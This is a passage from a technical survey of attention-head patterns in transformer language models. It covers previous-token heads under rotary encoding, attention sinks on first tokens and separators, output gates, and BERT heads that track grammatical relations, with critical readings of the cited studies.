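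In Gemma 7B, an open model from Google, each head has 128 pairs, and the slowest turns only about 1/10,000 of a radian per token. Barbero and colleagues measured the average length of the query and key arrows in each pair, which limits how much that pair can affect the score. Most of the length was in the slow pairs. In the first layer, two of the 16 heads stood out for their use of the fast pairs. One attended to the current token and the other to the previous token. Llama 3.1 8B also had a current-token head in its last layer that relied on fast pairs. The formula predicts this, since the slowest pairs turn so little between neighbouring tokens that they hardly affect which one a head attends to based on position.

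Barbero and colleagues also checked how closely Gemma's heads follow the ideal construction by comparing each score with the highest value that the lengths of its query and key would allow. In a short text, the current-token head in the first layer reached about 70% to 81% of that maximum for most tokens, while the previous-token head reached only 18% to 45%. They expected the previous-token head to fall further short because it has to learn a rotation for every pair instead of making queries and keys equal. Its stripe is still very sharp, because the previous token scored at least 10.6 higher than the current one, which the softmax turns into a weight at least about 40,000 times as large.

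The formula assumes that a head's queries and keys hardly change from token to token. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, tested this in Gemma-7B, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, all open models from 2024. They looked for "slash" patterns, their name for the diagonal stripes, and scored each head by its average weight at one offset:

slash score at offset Δ = average of αᵢ,ᵢ₋Δ over the tokens i

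A head qualified if its score was at least 0.1 on texts of 6,000 tokens. Evenly spread attention would score below 0.002 at small offsets, so 0.1 is well above chance, but a head that scores 0.1 may still send most of its attention elsewhere. All three models had heads that qualified at offsets below five.

For these heads, Cheng and colleagues calculated the share of the queries' total squared length, before rotation, that lay along a single direction, and did the same for the keys. In each model, the average share was above 0.9 for the queries, the keys, or both, and lower in other heads. The lengths of the queries and keys also varied little. The formula applies when both queries and keys are nearly constant, so it describes these heads approximately.

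The queries and keys in these heads are nearly constant, which is surprising because the token vectors entering the heads vary a great deal. In the first layer of Gemma and Llama, Cheng and colleagues traced this constancy to a component that all the token vectors share and that the query and key matrices pick out. In Qwen, they attribute it to the large size of a fixed vector that the model adds to every query and key.

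In another test, Cheng and colleagues fed the models 500 texts of 6,000 random tokens. The stripes remained, and most heads kept more than half of their original score. This supports the claim that the trained weights produce the stripe regardless of the text. Cheng and colleagues go further and conclude that the pattern is intrinsic to the architecture, but the lengths and starting angles in the formula come from training.

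They then switched off the rotation in a few pairs at a time. Switching it off in fast pairs lowered the scores in all three models. The effect was milder for medium pairs and smallest for slow pairs. This agrees with the findings in Gemma, except that medium pairs also matter here. The worked example suggests why, since the slower of its two pairs removes the echo.

A head may not need many rotating pairs to attend to the previous token. In *Through the Bottleneck*, S, Sojitra and Chauhan (2026) trained a 114-million-parameter model with latent attention, a memory-saving design from DeepSeek that computes keys and values from a compressed vector. Each query and key had 48 numbers that carried content without rotation and 16 that rotated in eight pairs. Three heads still gave the previous token an average of 0.95 to 0.97 of their attention. The compressed vector contained little information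 about position. In the layer with the model's induction heads, a simple classifier trained on this vector identified which of 16 stretches of the text a token came from only 21.7% of the time, compared with 6.25% for guessing. The rotating pairs therefore probably produce the attention to the previous token, although S and colleagues did not switch them off to check.

### One extreme head or several weaker ones

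Xu found exactly one previous-token head with extreme selectivity in each of three small models:

| Model | Layer (counting from 0) | Selectivity | Implied weight on the previous token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-style model, 124M parameters | 6 | 27,776 | 0.991 |
| Pythia 160M | 3 | 81,792 | 0.997 |
| Pythia 410M | 5 | 23,634 | 0.989 |

The conversion in the last column assumes, as in the discussion of selectivity above, that Xu divided by the average attention on the other 255 tokens. Xu suggests that every model compresses one degree of freedom into a single near-perfect previous-token head.

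This may not be a general rule, because the evidence comes from three models with one training run each, and the ratio exaggerates differences near the top of the scale. On the same assumption, a head that gives 99% of its attention to the previous token would score about 25,000, while one that gives 90% would score about 2,300. The three models also contain many ordinary previous-token heads. Xu ranked heads by how varied their outputs were during training, and nine of the top 30 in the 124M model were of this type.

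Xu's results for larger models are less consistent. Pythia 1B has two heads with selectivities above a million. In OLMoE, which has about a billion active parameters, the three strongest heads score 5,178, 2,369 and 2,088, so none is far ahead of the others. OLMo 1B has a clear leader, which scores 10,477 against 654 for the next head. The latent-attention model has three heads of nearly equal strength instead of one leader.

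Previous-token attention can also be spread across several heads. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* examines a 67-million-parameter model in which the strongest previous-token head gives only about 60% of its attention to the previous token. Most other heads in the same layer are at least weakly involved. Removing one component of the layer's query matrix sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in all the heads that had attended strongly to them. Removing other query components made no visible difference. The critical component is active on every token, which fits the near-constant queries that Cheng and colleagues found in larger models.

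The heads that attend to the previous token seem to copy different information from it. Their value matrices mostly take input from different parts of the residual stream, so together the heads could move more of the previous token's vector than one head could. The paper describes this as weak evidence because the overlaps were close to what random matrices would give.

### What the copied information is for

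A previous-token head adds information about one token to the position of the next. In "New York", for example, the vector at "York" can then encode that "New" came before it. Induction heads, described below, depend on this information. A second previous-token head in a later layer can move the information one token further, so a chain of these heads can carry context across several positions.

Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025), in *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models*, found evidence that a previous-token head in Qwen2.5-1.5B supplies more than the identity of the previous token. They built sequences in which the same few tokens recurred in several different orders, so the model had to identify the current order to predict the next token. When they removed this head, an induction head in the next layer still attended mostly to tokens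 that had followed earlier copies of the current token, but it almost completely lost its preference for copies from the right order.

The same model also has a local-window head, which attends to the previous token and several tokens before it. To measure such heads, S and colleagues add up the attention within a five-token window, while Xu averages the attention to tokens two to five steps back. If the window includes the previous token, a pure previous-token head scores high on the first measure and low on the second. Sliding-window layers force their heads to attend locally, so some local patterns are not learned.

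The role of heads that attend to the current token is less clear, because the residual stream already carries that token's vector forward. Barbero and colleagues wonder whether the pattern is a "training 'bug'". These heads were common in Xu's 124M model, where they made up 14 of the top 30. They can still transform the token's vector through their value and output matrices, even though they move nothing between positions.

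### Where the pattern weakens

Stripes fade at long distances. Cheng and colleagues found some at offsets above 1,000, with average scores of only around 0.001. At an offset of 1,000 in a 6,000-token text, evenly spread attention would give about 0.0004, so these heads favour the distant position only slightly. Rotary encoding does allow sharp peaks at long distances, since Barbero and colleagues prove that for any query and any distance, some key gives the highest score at exactly that distance.

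A head's label can also depend on the token position used to classify it. Xu classified heads at the last token and then repeated the test at four earlier positions. Seven of the nine previous-token heads in the 124M model kept their label at every position.

Other heads combine position with content. In Gemma 7B, Barbero and colleagues found a head that attends to the previous token only if it is an apostrophe, as when "m" follows the apostrophe in "I'm". Otherwise it attends to the marker at the start of the text. An apostrophe in the previous position scores about 7, the start marker about 2, and everything else near or below zero. The fast pairs locate the previous token. One very slow pair adds about 1.6 to the start marker's score and subtracts about 5.3 from every other token's, so the start marker scores highest unless the previous token is an apostrophe, which scores high enough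 to overcome the penalty. A test that averages over ordinary text would probably miss this head, because most tokens do not follow an apostrophe.

Layers without explicit position encoding, such as the full-attention layers of Kimi K3, lack the mechanism behind most of these results. A head in such a layer could attend reliably to the previous token only by using order information that earlier layers had added to the residual stream.

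## Heads that attend to the first token, separators and punctuation

The apostrophe head in Gemma 7B attends to the start marker whenever the previous token is not an apostrophe. Many heads have a similar default target, which is usually a separator or punctuation mark in BERT and the first token in autoregressive models. So much attention goes to these defaults that any comparison of average attention between models has to account for them.

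### Separators and punctuation in BERT

Clark and colleagues found that more than half of all attention in layers 6 to 10 of BERT went to the separator token. Most of their passages were 128 tokens long and contained two separators, which would together have received about 1/64 of the attention if it had been spread evenly. Heads in the early layers favoured the marker that opens the input, and heads in the deepest layers favoured full stops and commas. A second version of BERT, which ignores capital letters, had a similar pattern, so the pattern is unlikely to be an accident of one training run.

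Attention heads can reliably default to these tokens. Every BERT input contains [CLS] and [SEP], which are never masked during training, and full stops and commas are the most common tokens in the text apart from "the".

One possible explanation is that separators collect a summary of the passage for other heads to read. A separator would have to attend broadly to build such a summary. Instead, separators gave more than 90% of their attention to themselves and each other. (This does not rule out that the broad heads in BERT's lowest layers had already brought in some information from the passage.)

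Clark and colleagues preferred another explanation, that attending to a separator is a "no-op", a way for a head to do nothing. In the head that links direct objects to their verbs, words that are not nouns mostly attend to the separator. They also measured how much BERT's training loss L responds to a small change in each attention weight:

∂L/∂αᵢⱼ = (∂L/∂oᵢ) · vⱼ

This gradient is small if the value vector vⱼ is short or points in a direction that hardly affects the prediction. The gradients for attention to separators were very small from layer 5 onward, where that attention becomes heavy. This fits Kobayashi and colleagues' finding that heavily weighted separators tend to have short vectors.

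However, the gradient describes the effect of changing one weight while all the others stay fixed. In practice, a head's weights must sum to 1, so any attention taken from the separator has to go to other tokens. The small gradients show that the separator itself adds little to the output, but not that the head would work equally well without a separator to attend to.

### The first token in autoregressive models

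*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) traces the first reports of a similar pattern to 2019, when researchers called it "null attention". The current name, "attention sink", comes from *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023), which aimed to run models on texts of unlimited length.

An autoregressive model stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens, so its memory use grows with the text. Keeping only the most recent ones limits this growth, but Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, recount that perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by orders of magnitude once the first few tokens dropped out of memory. Keeping four initial tokens in memory brought perplexity back down, although those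 tokens carried almost no meaning.

Xiao and colleagues then trained two models with 160 million parameters each. For one, they added a token to the start of every training text to serve as the sink. Both models learned at about the same pace. The ordinary model needed several initial tokens in memory to stay stable, while the other needed only the added token, and its heads concentrated their attention on that token in all layers.

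### How a sink switches a head off

Suppose a head is processing the last token of a 100-token text. It gives the first token a score of 6.8, a token that matches its query a score of 10, and every other token a score of 0. The first token's value vector has length 0.1, the matching token's has length 4, and the average of the other value vectors has length 1.

| | First token | Matching token | All other tokens |
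|---|---|---|---|
| No match in the text: weight | 0.90 | – | 0.10 |
| No match in the text: length added to output | 0.09 | – | 0.10 |
| One match in the text: weight | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.004 |
| One match in the text: length added to output | 0.004 | 3.83 | 0.004 |

The head adds a long vector when there is a match. Otherwise, the first token takes 90% of the weight and the head adds almost nothing. Removing the first token when there is no match would raise the combined weight of the other tokens from 10% to 100%, so the head would add ten times as much irrelevant material. The same thing would happen in many heads at once, which could plausibly explain the failure that Xiao and colleagues ran into.

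Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, put the arithmetic in general form. If the sink's value vector is close to zero, then

output ≈ (1 − α₀) × (average value of the other tokens)

where α₀ is the weight on the sink, and the weights within the average are rescaled to sum to 1. The factor in front works like a volume control. Writing s₀ for the sink's score and sⱼ for the others, it equals

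1 − α₀ = σ(ln Σⱼ exp(sⱼ) − s₀)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The head is loud when the other tokens' combined score exceeds the sink's, and quiet when it does not.

The approximation depends on the value vector being short, which it is in practice. Fu and colleagues found that the first token's value was close to zero in several standard models, and that setting it to exactly zero barely reduced performance. Barbero and colleagues found that, in the Gemma apostrophe head, the start marker had the shortest value vector and the apostrophe had the longest.

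In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) found that the first token in Llama 3 8B got high scores because its key pointed in nearly the same direction as most tokens' queries. The key was shorter than average, even though from an early layer onward a few enormous entries made the token's residual-stream vector far longer than those of other tokens. The first token can attend only to itself, so its key does not depend on the rest of the text. Training can therefore align the queries with this key as if it were a constant, which is why Gu and colleagues compare the first token to a bias term.

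### When sinks form

Gu and colleagues count a head as having a sink if the first token receives an average weight above 0.3, usually in texts of 64 tokens. They applied this test to three kinds of input:

| Model | Ordinary text | Random tokens | One token repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 77% | 70% | 62% |
| Mistral 7B | 97% | 75% | 0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 92% | 90% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 99% | 91% | 0% |

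Most heads kept their attention sinks when the text was meaningless. Repeating one token removed the sinks in the three models with rotary encoding. Gu and colleagues prove that when a text is one token repeated from the start, such models produce the same vector at every position, so every token resembles a first token and the attention is spread among them. GPT-2's learned position vectors still distinguish the first position, which probably explains why it kept its sinks.

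Gu and colleagues trained small Llama-style models on 5 billion tokens to see when sinks appear. Sinks emerged between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of 20,000 and then became stronger. Lower learning rates delayed and weakened them, and they were absent from models trained on too little data. Weight decay, which shrinks a model's parameters during training, raised the share of heads with sinks from 15% without it to 41% at a setting of 0.5, but at much higher settings the model predicted poorly and the sinks vanished. In a model that treated the first five tokens as a shared prefix, sinks also formed on prefix tokens other than the first.

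The most informative change was to replace the softmax with a sigmoid that scores each token separately, so that a head's weights no longer had to sum to 1. When Gu and colleagues did this, no sinks formed in models of up to a billion parameters. This is strong evidence that the sum-to-1 rule is a cause of sinks, though they say only that it is at least part of the cause.

Rizwan and colleagues instead kept the softmax and changed the training objective, using models of about a million parameters trained to find a value hidden in a text. The first token received 31.6% of the attention on average when the training loss covered every position, and 4.9% when it covered only the final answer. They conclude that the objective, not the architecture, produces the sink. The sigmoid result suggests that both matter, and that a sink requires many positions where there is little useful to attend to,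 plus a rule that forces the attention weights to sum to one. The experiment is also small, and both versions answered only about a third of the questions correctly, when picking a value from the text at random would have scored 25%.

### How common first-token heads are

The share of heads that default to the first token differs widely between models. The figures in the middle column come from *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026), except the one for the 124M model, which comes from Xu's earlier work on selectivity. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) retested the three largest models and provides the figures in the last column.

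| Model | First-token heads | Second measurement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-style model, 124M | 20.1% | – |
| Pythia 160M | 43.1% | – |
| Pythia 410M | 58.1% | – |
| Pythia 1B | 53.9% | 57.8% |
| OLMoE (1B active parameters) | 68.0% | 75.8% |
| OLMo 1B | 78.1% | 80.9% |

Xu reports a range of 43% to 78% for 1B-class models, but the 43% is for Pythia 160M. The three models with about a billion active parameters range from 54% to 78%, or from 58% to 81% in the second measurement.

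These percentages are shares of heads, not of attention. Xu's selectivity threshold is low (a weight of about 0.12 in a 256-token text), so a head that barely meets it could put most of its attention on other tokens, as long as no other pattern Xu tested had a higher selectivity. Gu and colleagues use a stricter threshold of 0.3, but on shorter texts, where a larger share of heads tends to pass.

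In BLOOM, a family of open models, the threshold for counting a head as a sink hardly matters. *Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers* (2026) found that BLOOM's heads gave the first token either almost none of their attention or more than 80% of it, with very few in between. In the version with 1.7 billion parameters, 136 of the 384 heads (35.4%) gave it between 50% and 95% of their attention, and three more gave it over 95%. These sinks formed even though BLOOM's position method, ALiBi, lowers a token's attention score in proportion to its distance.

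Barbero and colleagues report two figures for Llama 3.1 405B, the largest Llama 3 model. In a typical prompt, almost 80% of the attention went to the start marker, and 80% of the heads formed strong sinks. If the second figure uses their standard threshold of 0.3, it guarantees only that the marker received at least 24% of all attention (0.8 × 0.3). The first figure is the stronger claim, but it describes a single prompt.

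Xu found no first-token heads in the first two layers of the three larger models at any stage of training. These heads appeared first in the middle layers, and late or never in the layers just above the bottom two. Xu calls their absence from the bottom layers an architectural property. But the apostrophe head, which is in Gemma's first layer, attends to the start marker most of the time, so the pattern may hold for the models Xu tested without following from the transformer design.

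### A null position or a store of information

Rizwan and colleagues describe two rival accounts of what sinks are for. A sink may be a null position for heads with nothing useful to attend to, or a place where the model stores information for later use.

The causal mask severely limits the second account, that these tokens store information, because it prevents the first token's vector from holding any information about the text that follows. If every text opens with the same start marker, heads can get only a constant from it. Storage is more plausible for BERT's separators, which can attend to the whole passage, or for the sinks that sometimes form on later tokens with little meaning of their own.

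Several experiments support the null account. Fu and colleagues zeroed the first token's value without much harm to the model, which suggests that heads read nothing important there. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) removed heads one at a time and measured the effect on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. In the deeper layers, removing the heads that attended most to the first token tended to affect the score least.

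*BOS Summary* (2026) gave the first token content specific to the prompt. The token's share of attention fell in all five combinations of model and input type, and the attention moved to the question and the passage or image. The null account predicts this, because a token with relevant content is a poor place for a head to put attention it doesn't need elsewhere. But changing the token's content can also change its key, so its share could have fallen only because the change disrupted a query-key match learned in training.

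A head can attend heavily to the first token and still affect the model's answer. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, studied how Gemma-2 9B learns from examples such as "1+1=3" to add one to every sum. They found that some of the heads with a direct effect on the answer were in the last two layers and attended mainly to the current token and the start marker. They also showed that other heads in the circuit feed information into the values of these heads. That information probably arrives through the current token, so the start marker could still be a null position.

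Xu's test of heads on a different task is harder to interpret. Each prompt stated where two people live, and the model had to name the city of one of them. Removing five heads from Pythia 1B raised its accuracy from 49.0% to 86.4%, and four of the five were first-token heads. Xu attributes the gain to removing a signal that these heads normally add from the first token and that interferes with the answer. But on this task the heads gave roughly 0.30 to 0.40 of their attention to the correct city and 0.20 to 0.34 to the wrong one, so they could also have lowered accuracy by promoting the wrong city, without any signal from the first token. In OLMo 1B, all five heads selected in the same way were first-token heads, and removing three of them individually lowered accuracy by 6, 10 and 17 percentage points. Many first-token heads evidently have another function that a label based on their main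 attention pattern does not show.

Barbero and colleagues accept the null account and ask why models need so many inactive heads. They argue that sinks prevent over-mixing. Each attention layer averages information across tokens, and after many layers the tokens' vectors can become too similar to be useful. They derive a bound on how strongly one token can affect another, which depends on the product of the attention weights along each path between them. For a path through three layers with a weight of 0.2 in each, the product is 0.008. If a sink absorbs 80% of the attention in each layer, the weights fall to 0.04 and the product falls to 0.000064, a reduction by a factor of 125.

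If the argument is right, sinks should be stronger in larger models and in models trained on longer texts. Barbero and colleagues confirmed both, using the Llama 3.1 family and models they trained themselves. They also changed one word in a prompt to Gemma 7B, for example "greatest" to "best", and found that the change spread much further through the other tokens' vectors when they removed the start marker. But removing the marker puts Gemma in a situation it was not trained for, so this test shows only that the trained model depends on its sink, not that a model trained without one would over-mix.

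### Output gates and learnable sinks

If sinks exist because heads have no other way to do nothing, giving heads another way should make the sinks disappear. Removing sinks could also have practical benefits. Fu and colleagues found that in standard models the queries cluster around the first token's key while the other keys lie away from it, and they argue that this leaves less room to distinguish between the remaining tokens. The huge activations that accompany sinks also make models harder to compress.

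An output gate, which Qwen3-Next uses, multiplies each head's output by a number between 0 and 1 that it computes from the current token's vector:

gate = σ(w · xᵢ)

where w is a learned vector for that head. Rizwan and colleagues summarise the main test, which Qiu and colleagues published in 2025 using a model with 15 billion parameters. Without a gate, the first token received 46.7% of the attention on average, and 83% in one layer. With a separate gate for each head, the average fell to 4.8%. A gate shared by all heads left it at 30.1%, as one would expect if different heads need to switch off on different tokens. The gated model also did better on RULER, a test of retrieval from long texts, scoring 58.8 against 31.7 at 128,000 tokens.

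Rizwan and colleagues did not reproduce the effect in their million-parameter models. The first token's share of attention fell from 31.6% without gates to 26.1% with them, but the three ungated runs alone ranged from 8.9% to 45.5%. The gates averaged 0.686, against 0.116 in the larger model, so the small models had barely learned to close them. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about gates in well-trained models.

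GPT-OSS instead relies on a learned term in its softmax denominator, called a learnable sink. Fu and colleagues state that it eliminates the first-token sink. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result from adding one to a 10-billion-parameter pilot model at the AI company MiniMax. The learnable sink absorbed much of the attention in some heads, but in others it received little and the first token remained the main sink. It did not consistently improve perplexity, so the team left it out of the final design.

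One possible reason is that the learnable sink has a fixed score in each head, whereas the first token's score depends on the query. A head can therefore use the first token to switch off more readily for some tokens than for others. With the learnable sink, it can do this only indirectly, through the scores of the remaining tokens. Lai and colleagues did not test this explanation.

Sinks also form readily in Lai and colleagues' main model, which selects a limited number of blocks of earlier text for each token to attend to. They at first forced the model to include the opening block. When they dropped that rule, the model still learned to select the block, and every head they sampled in two layers gave the first token a substantial share of its attention.

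Removing the visible sink does not make every head active. Fu and colleagues calculated the average volume factor for each head in Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-Next-80B, using the gate value for Qwen3-Next. In all three models, some heads were consistently active and many others contributed very little. In Llama, a large weight on the first token indicates that a head is inactive. In Qwen3-Next, the attention weights still sum to 1 before the gate is applied, so a head can show a clear pattern over real words while the gate removes nearly all of its output. Interpreting attention tables from such a model therefore requires the gate values as well.

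## Heads that follow a single grammatical relation

The BERT head that links direct objects to their verbs became the standard example of a syntactic head. It comes from a burst of studies between 2018 and 2020, mostly on English. BERT has dominated the subject ever since. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 papers on what transformers learn about grammar, and BERT and its variants accounted for 58% of the results.

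### The best head for each relation in BERT

Clark and colleagues applied the most-attended-word test to all 144 heads of the smaller BERT, using annotated Wall Street Journal text. They tested both directions of attention and reported the best head for each relation. In the table, 8-10 means the tenth head of the eighth layer. The last column gives the head's gain over the best fixed offset as a share of the gain a perfect head would make.

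| Relation | Example | Head | Accuracy | Best fixed offset | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb particle | shut *down* | 6-7 | 99.1% | 91.4% | 90% |
| Determiner | *the* dog | 8-11 | 94.3% | 51.7% | 88% |
| Direct object | chased a *cat* | 8-10 | 86.8% | 40.0% | 78% |
| Passive auxiliary | *was* sold | 4-10 | 82.5% | 40.5% | 71% |
| Object of a preposition | on the *table* | 9-6 | 76.3% | 34.6% | 64% |
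| Possessive | *its* plant | 7-6 | 80.5% | 47.7% | 63% |
| Clause marker | *because* it rained | 8-2 | 50.7% | 14.5% | 42% |
| Clause as complement | said it *rained* | 8-1 | 48.8% | 12.4% | 42% |
| Auxiliary | *has* barked | 4-10 | 81.1% | 71.5% | 34% |
| Subject | *dogs* bark | 8-2 | 58.5% | 45.5% | 24% |
| Adjective | *muddy* dog | 4-10 | 75.6% | 68.3% | 23% |
| Adverb | *often* barks | 7-6 | 48.8% | 40.2% | 14% |
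| Preposition | sat *on* | 7-4 | 66.7% | 61.8% | 13% |
| Noun compound | *stock* market | 4-10 | 70.4% | 70.2% | 1% |

The fixed offset does poorly on determiners and direct objects because the distance between the two words varies. A determiner may come right before its noun ("the dog") or several words earlier ("the very muddy dog"), so the next-word rule is right only about half the time. For direct objects, the best rule picks the word two places back, which works for "chased a cat" but not for "chased cats" or "chased a muddy cat". Head 8-10 more than doubles that rule's score.

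Noun compounds are the opposite case. The annotation links every noun in a compound to the last one, so in "oil price futures" both "oil" and "price" depend on "futures". A head that attended from each noun to the next would get "price" right and "oil" wrong, as the next-word rule does. Clark and colleagues did not test whether head 4-10 behaves this way, but that would explain why its score is almost equal to the rule's.

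The gap in percentage points can understate or overstate a head's performance. The gap for verb particles is only 7.7 points, but the positional rule is already accurate and the head makes up nearly all of the remaining shortfall. The rule fails for more than half of subjects, so finding them clearly takes more than position, but the best head makes up only about a quarter of the shortfall.

Head 4-10 is the best head for four relations. On noun compounds it looks like a next-word head, but on passive auxiliaries it scores twice as high as the next-word rule. Whether a head counts as syntactic can therefore depend on which relation a researcher tests.

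### A head that departs from the annotation

The possessive head, 7-6, differs from the annotation in which word is the dependent. In "the company's plant", the annotation makes "company" depend on "plant", but in the head *'s* attends to "plant". Clark and colleagues counted this as correct, so the 80.5% includes it. They saw the mismatch as a sign that the behaviour is a by-product of BERT's training and does not copy a human design, but copying was not a serious possibility because BERT never saw the annotation. The case better shows that a strict score can miss a regular pattern. The head may be following whichever token marks possession, either *'s* or "its".

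Boleda (2025), in *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and continuous approaches to language*, uses the same head, 7-6, to argue that neural networks can behave almost like systems of discrete rules. In "its giant Renton, Wash., plant", "its" attends sharply to "plant" across five intervening tokens. But Boleda's definition of near-discrete behaviour requires a small unit that is causally involved in handling a single piece of linguistic information. Attention weights alone do not show that the head is causally involved, and 7-6 is also BERT's best head for adverbs, though a weak one.

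### Larger BERT models and RoBERTa

Htut and colleagues ran a similar test on the larger BERT and on RoBERTa, which has the same architecture but was trained longer on more data. They used 1,000 sentences of news and Wikipedia text, a different annotation scheme, and scores that ignore the direction of a link.

| Relation | BERT-large | RoBERTa-large | Best fixed offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner | 96.3% | 74.4% | 56.7% |
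| Direct object | 86.4% | 69.3% | 40.5% |
| Subject | 60.7% | 50.2% | 40.4% |
| Adjective | 84.0% | 79.3% | 78.7% |
| Adverb | 62.6% | 58.5% | 57.6% |

The BERT-large scores for determiners, objects and subjects are within about two points of the smaller BERT's. Since the network, text and annotation all differ, this is good evidence that the specialist heads are not peculiar to one model. For adjectives and adverbs, the heads again do little better than guessing from position.

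RoBERTa also has specialist heads, but they are less accurate than BERT's on nearly every relation, even though RoBERTa performs better on many language tasks. The accuracy of a model's best heads is therefore not a reliable measure of its skill with language. RoBERTa may spread the same links over more heads, or rely more on information already in the token vectors. Htut and colleagues did not test either possibility.

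Htut and colleagues also examined two copies of BERT-large after fine-tuning, or further training on a narrower task. One had learned to judge whether sentences are grammatical, and the other whether one sentence follows logically from another. The grammar task changed most scores by no more than two or three points, even though it seems more likely to sharpen syntactic heads. The logic task produced the largest change, raising accuracy on clauses that serve as subjects from 48.1% to 63.0%, but the test text contained only about 27 such clauses, so the number correct rose from 13 to 17. Accuracy after the logic task also rose from 26.6% to 34.5% on adverbial clauses, such as "when it rained", and fell a few points on several shorter links. Htut and colleagues suggest that the task encourages longer links, but the evidence is weak.

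### Translation encoders

Voita and colleagues looked for syntactic heads in translation encoders with six layers of eight heads. They took the grammatical links from an automatic parser, so some of the heads' apparent errors may be parser errors. The table gives the accuracy of the best head, then of the best fixed offset, for two English-to-Russian models, one trained on news and similar text and the other on film and television subtitles.

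| Direction of attention | News | Subtitles |
|---|---|---|
| Verb to subject | 45 / 35 | 77 / 45 |
| Subject to verb | 52 / 35 | 70 / 45 |
| Verb to object | 78 / 41 | 61 / 46 |
| Object to verb | 73 / 41 | 84 / 46 |
| Noun to adjective | 74 / 72 | 81 / 80 |
| Adjective to noun | 82 / 72 | 81 / 80 |
| Verb to adverb | 48 / 46 | 38 / 33 |
| Adverb to verb | 52 / 46 | 42 / 33 |

Objects and subjects meet the 10% criterion in both models. For adverbs, no head qualifies if 10% means ten percentage points above the baseline, but heads qualify in three of the four cases if it means one tenth more than the baseline.

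The two models differ most in how often a verb's attention identifies its subject, which is 45% of the time for the news model and 77% for the subtitle model. Voita and colleagues suggest that grammatical person causes this difference. Russian verbs change form with the person of the subject, so the model has to identify the subject to translate "I go" and "you go". In the news data, 91% of subjects are third person, which makes the verb form easy to choose. In the subtitles, only 47% are third person, while 32% are first person and 21% are second person.

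They did not test this explanation, and other differences could matter. Subtitle sentences average 8 tokens, against 24 in the news data, and the subtitle model learned from 6 million sentence pairs, against 2.5 million for the news model. Shorter sentences do make subjects easier to find, since the fixed offset's accuracy also rises, from 35% to 45%. But accuracy for objects improved only when the object attended to the verb. When the verb attended to the object, it fell from 78% to 61%, whereas one would expect it to rise if length and data were the only causes. The person hypothesis remains plausible, and testing it would require training models on sentences that differ only in the person of their subjects.

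### One relation across several heads

Both translation encoders and BERT can have several heads for the same relation. Limisiewicz and colleagues found pairs of BERT heads that divided a relation by distance. One head linked adjectives to nouns up to two positions away, and another linked them at longer distances, as with "stable" and "economy" in "a stable, green economy". Objects had a similar pair of heads.

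Limisiewicz and colleagues appear to number layers and heads from zero. In the numbering used above, their short-distance adjective head is 4-10 and their long-distance one is 8-11, which is also the best determiner head. Their short-distance object head is 8-10, the standard example of a direct-object head. Head 4-9 complements it by covering objects further from their verbs.

To measure how much combining heads helps with each relation, they started with the most accurate head and added another, up to four, whenever averaging in its attention matrix raised accuracy. The table shows the better direction of attention for each relation.

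| Relation | Best fixed offset | One head | Up to four heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner | 56.5% | 95.2% | 97.2% |
| Adjective | 78.3% | 90.6% | 93.8% |
| Object | 39.2% | 84.9% | 89.3% |
| Subject | 45.8% | 62.7% | 76.0% |
| Joined items ("apples and *pears*") | 31.7% | 47.4% | 58.8% |
| Noun modifier ("roof of the *house*") | 25.4% | 41.5% | 54.7% |

Determiners and objects gain little from averaging heads, because one head already finds most of them. Subjects gain 13.3 points, so single subject heads score modestly partly because BERT spreads that relation across heads. For most relations, two heads gave nearly all the improvement. But averaging also smooths out the errors of individual heads, so a gain does not prove that different heads cover different cases of a relation. The examples of heads splitting a relation by distance are more direct evidence, but Limisiewicz and colleagues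 do not measure how often this happens.

### One head across several relations

Many heads also follow more than one relation. Limisiewicz and colleagues found heads that each link adjectives, determiners and auxiliaries to their governors. The governor may be a noun or a verb, but in all three relations it is the main word of its phrase, so a head that attended to the main word of the current phrase would score well on all of them. The relations for which Clark and colleagues found head 4-10 to be the best also link a word to the main word of its phrase.

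Voita and colleagues found heads in translation encoders that linked subjects to verbs and also verbs to objects. For this reason, Pande and colleagues object to sorting heads into exclusive classes.

The number of syntactic heads therefore depends on the definition. Limisiewicz and Mareček (2020), in *Syntax Representation in Word Embeddings and Neural Networks*, compared the early studies and found that 0% to 8% of heads were syntactic in one set of translation encoders, 15% to 19% in another, and 46% in a study of BERT. The lowest range includes only heads whose attention yields a better parse of whole sentences than linking each word to the next. The middle range comes from applying the 10% criterion to four relations, and the highest figure comes from a study that covered many more relations. Because the studies counted heads differently, these shares do not show that BERT captures more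 grammar than a translation model.

### The effect of meaning on syntactic heads

A head that responded only to grammar would respond the same way to "The artist by the window painted a landscape" and "The window by the artist painted a landscape", since their structure is identical. McGee, Zhang and Blank (2026) tested whether heads in BERT and two autoregressive models do this in *Evidence Against Syntactic Encapsulation in Large Language Models*.

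They first repeated the search for the best heads in BERT. The direct-object head turned up in the same place, with an accuracy of 86.47% against 39.78% for the fixed offset. They then wrote 50 pairs of sentences for each of six relations, with one plausible and one implausible sentence in each pair, and compared the log-odds of the attention weight between the two related words:

logit(α) = ln(α / (1 − α))

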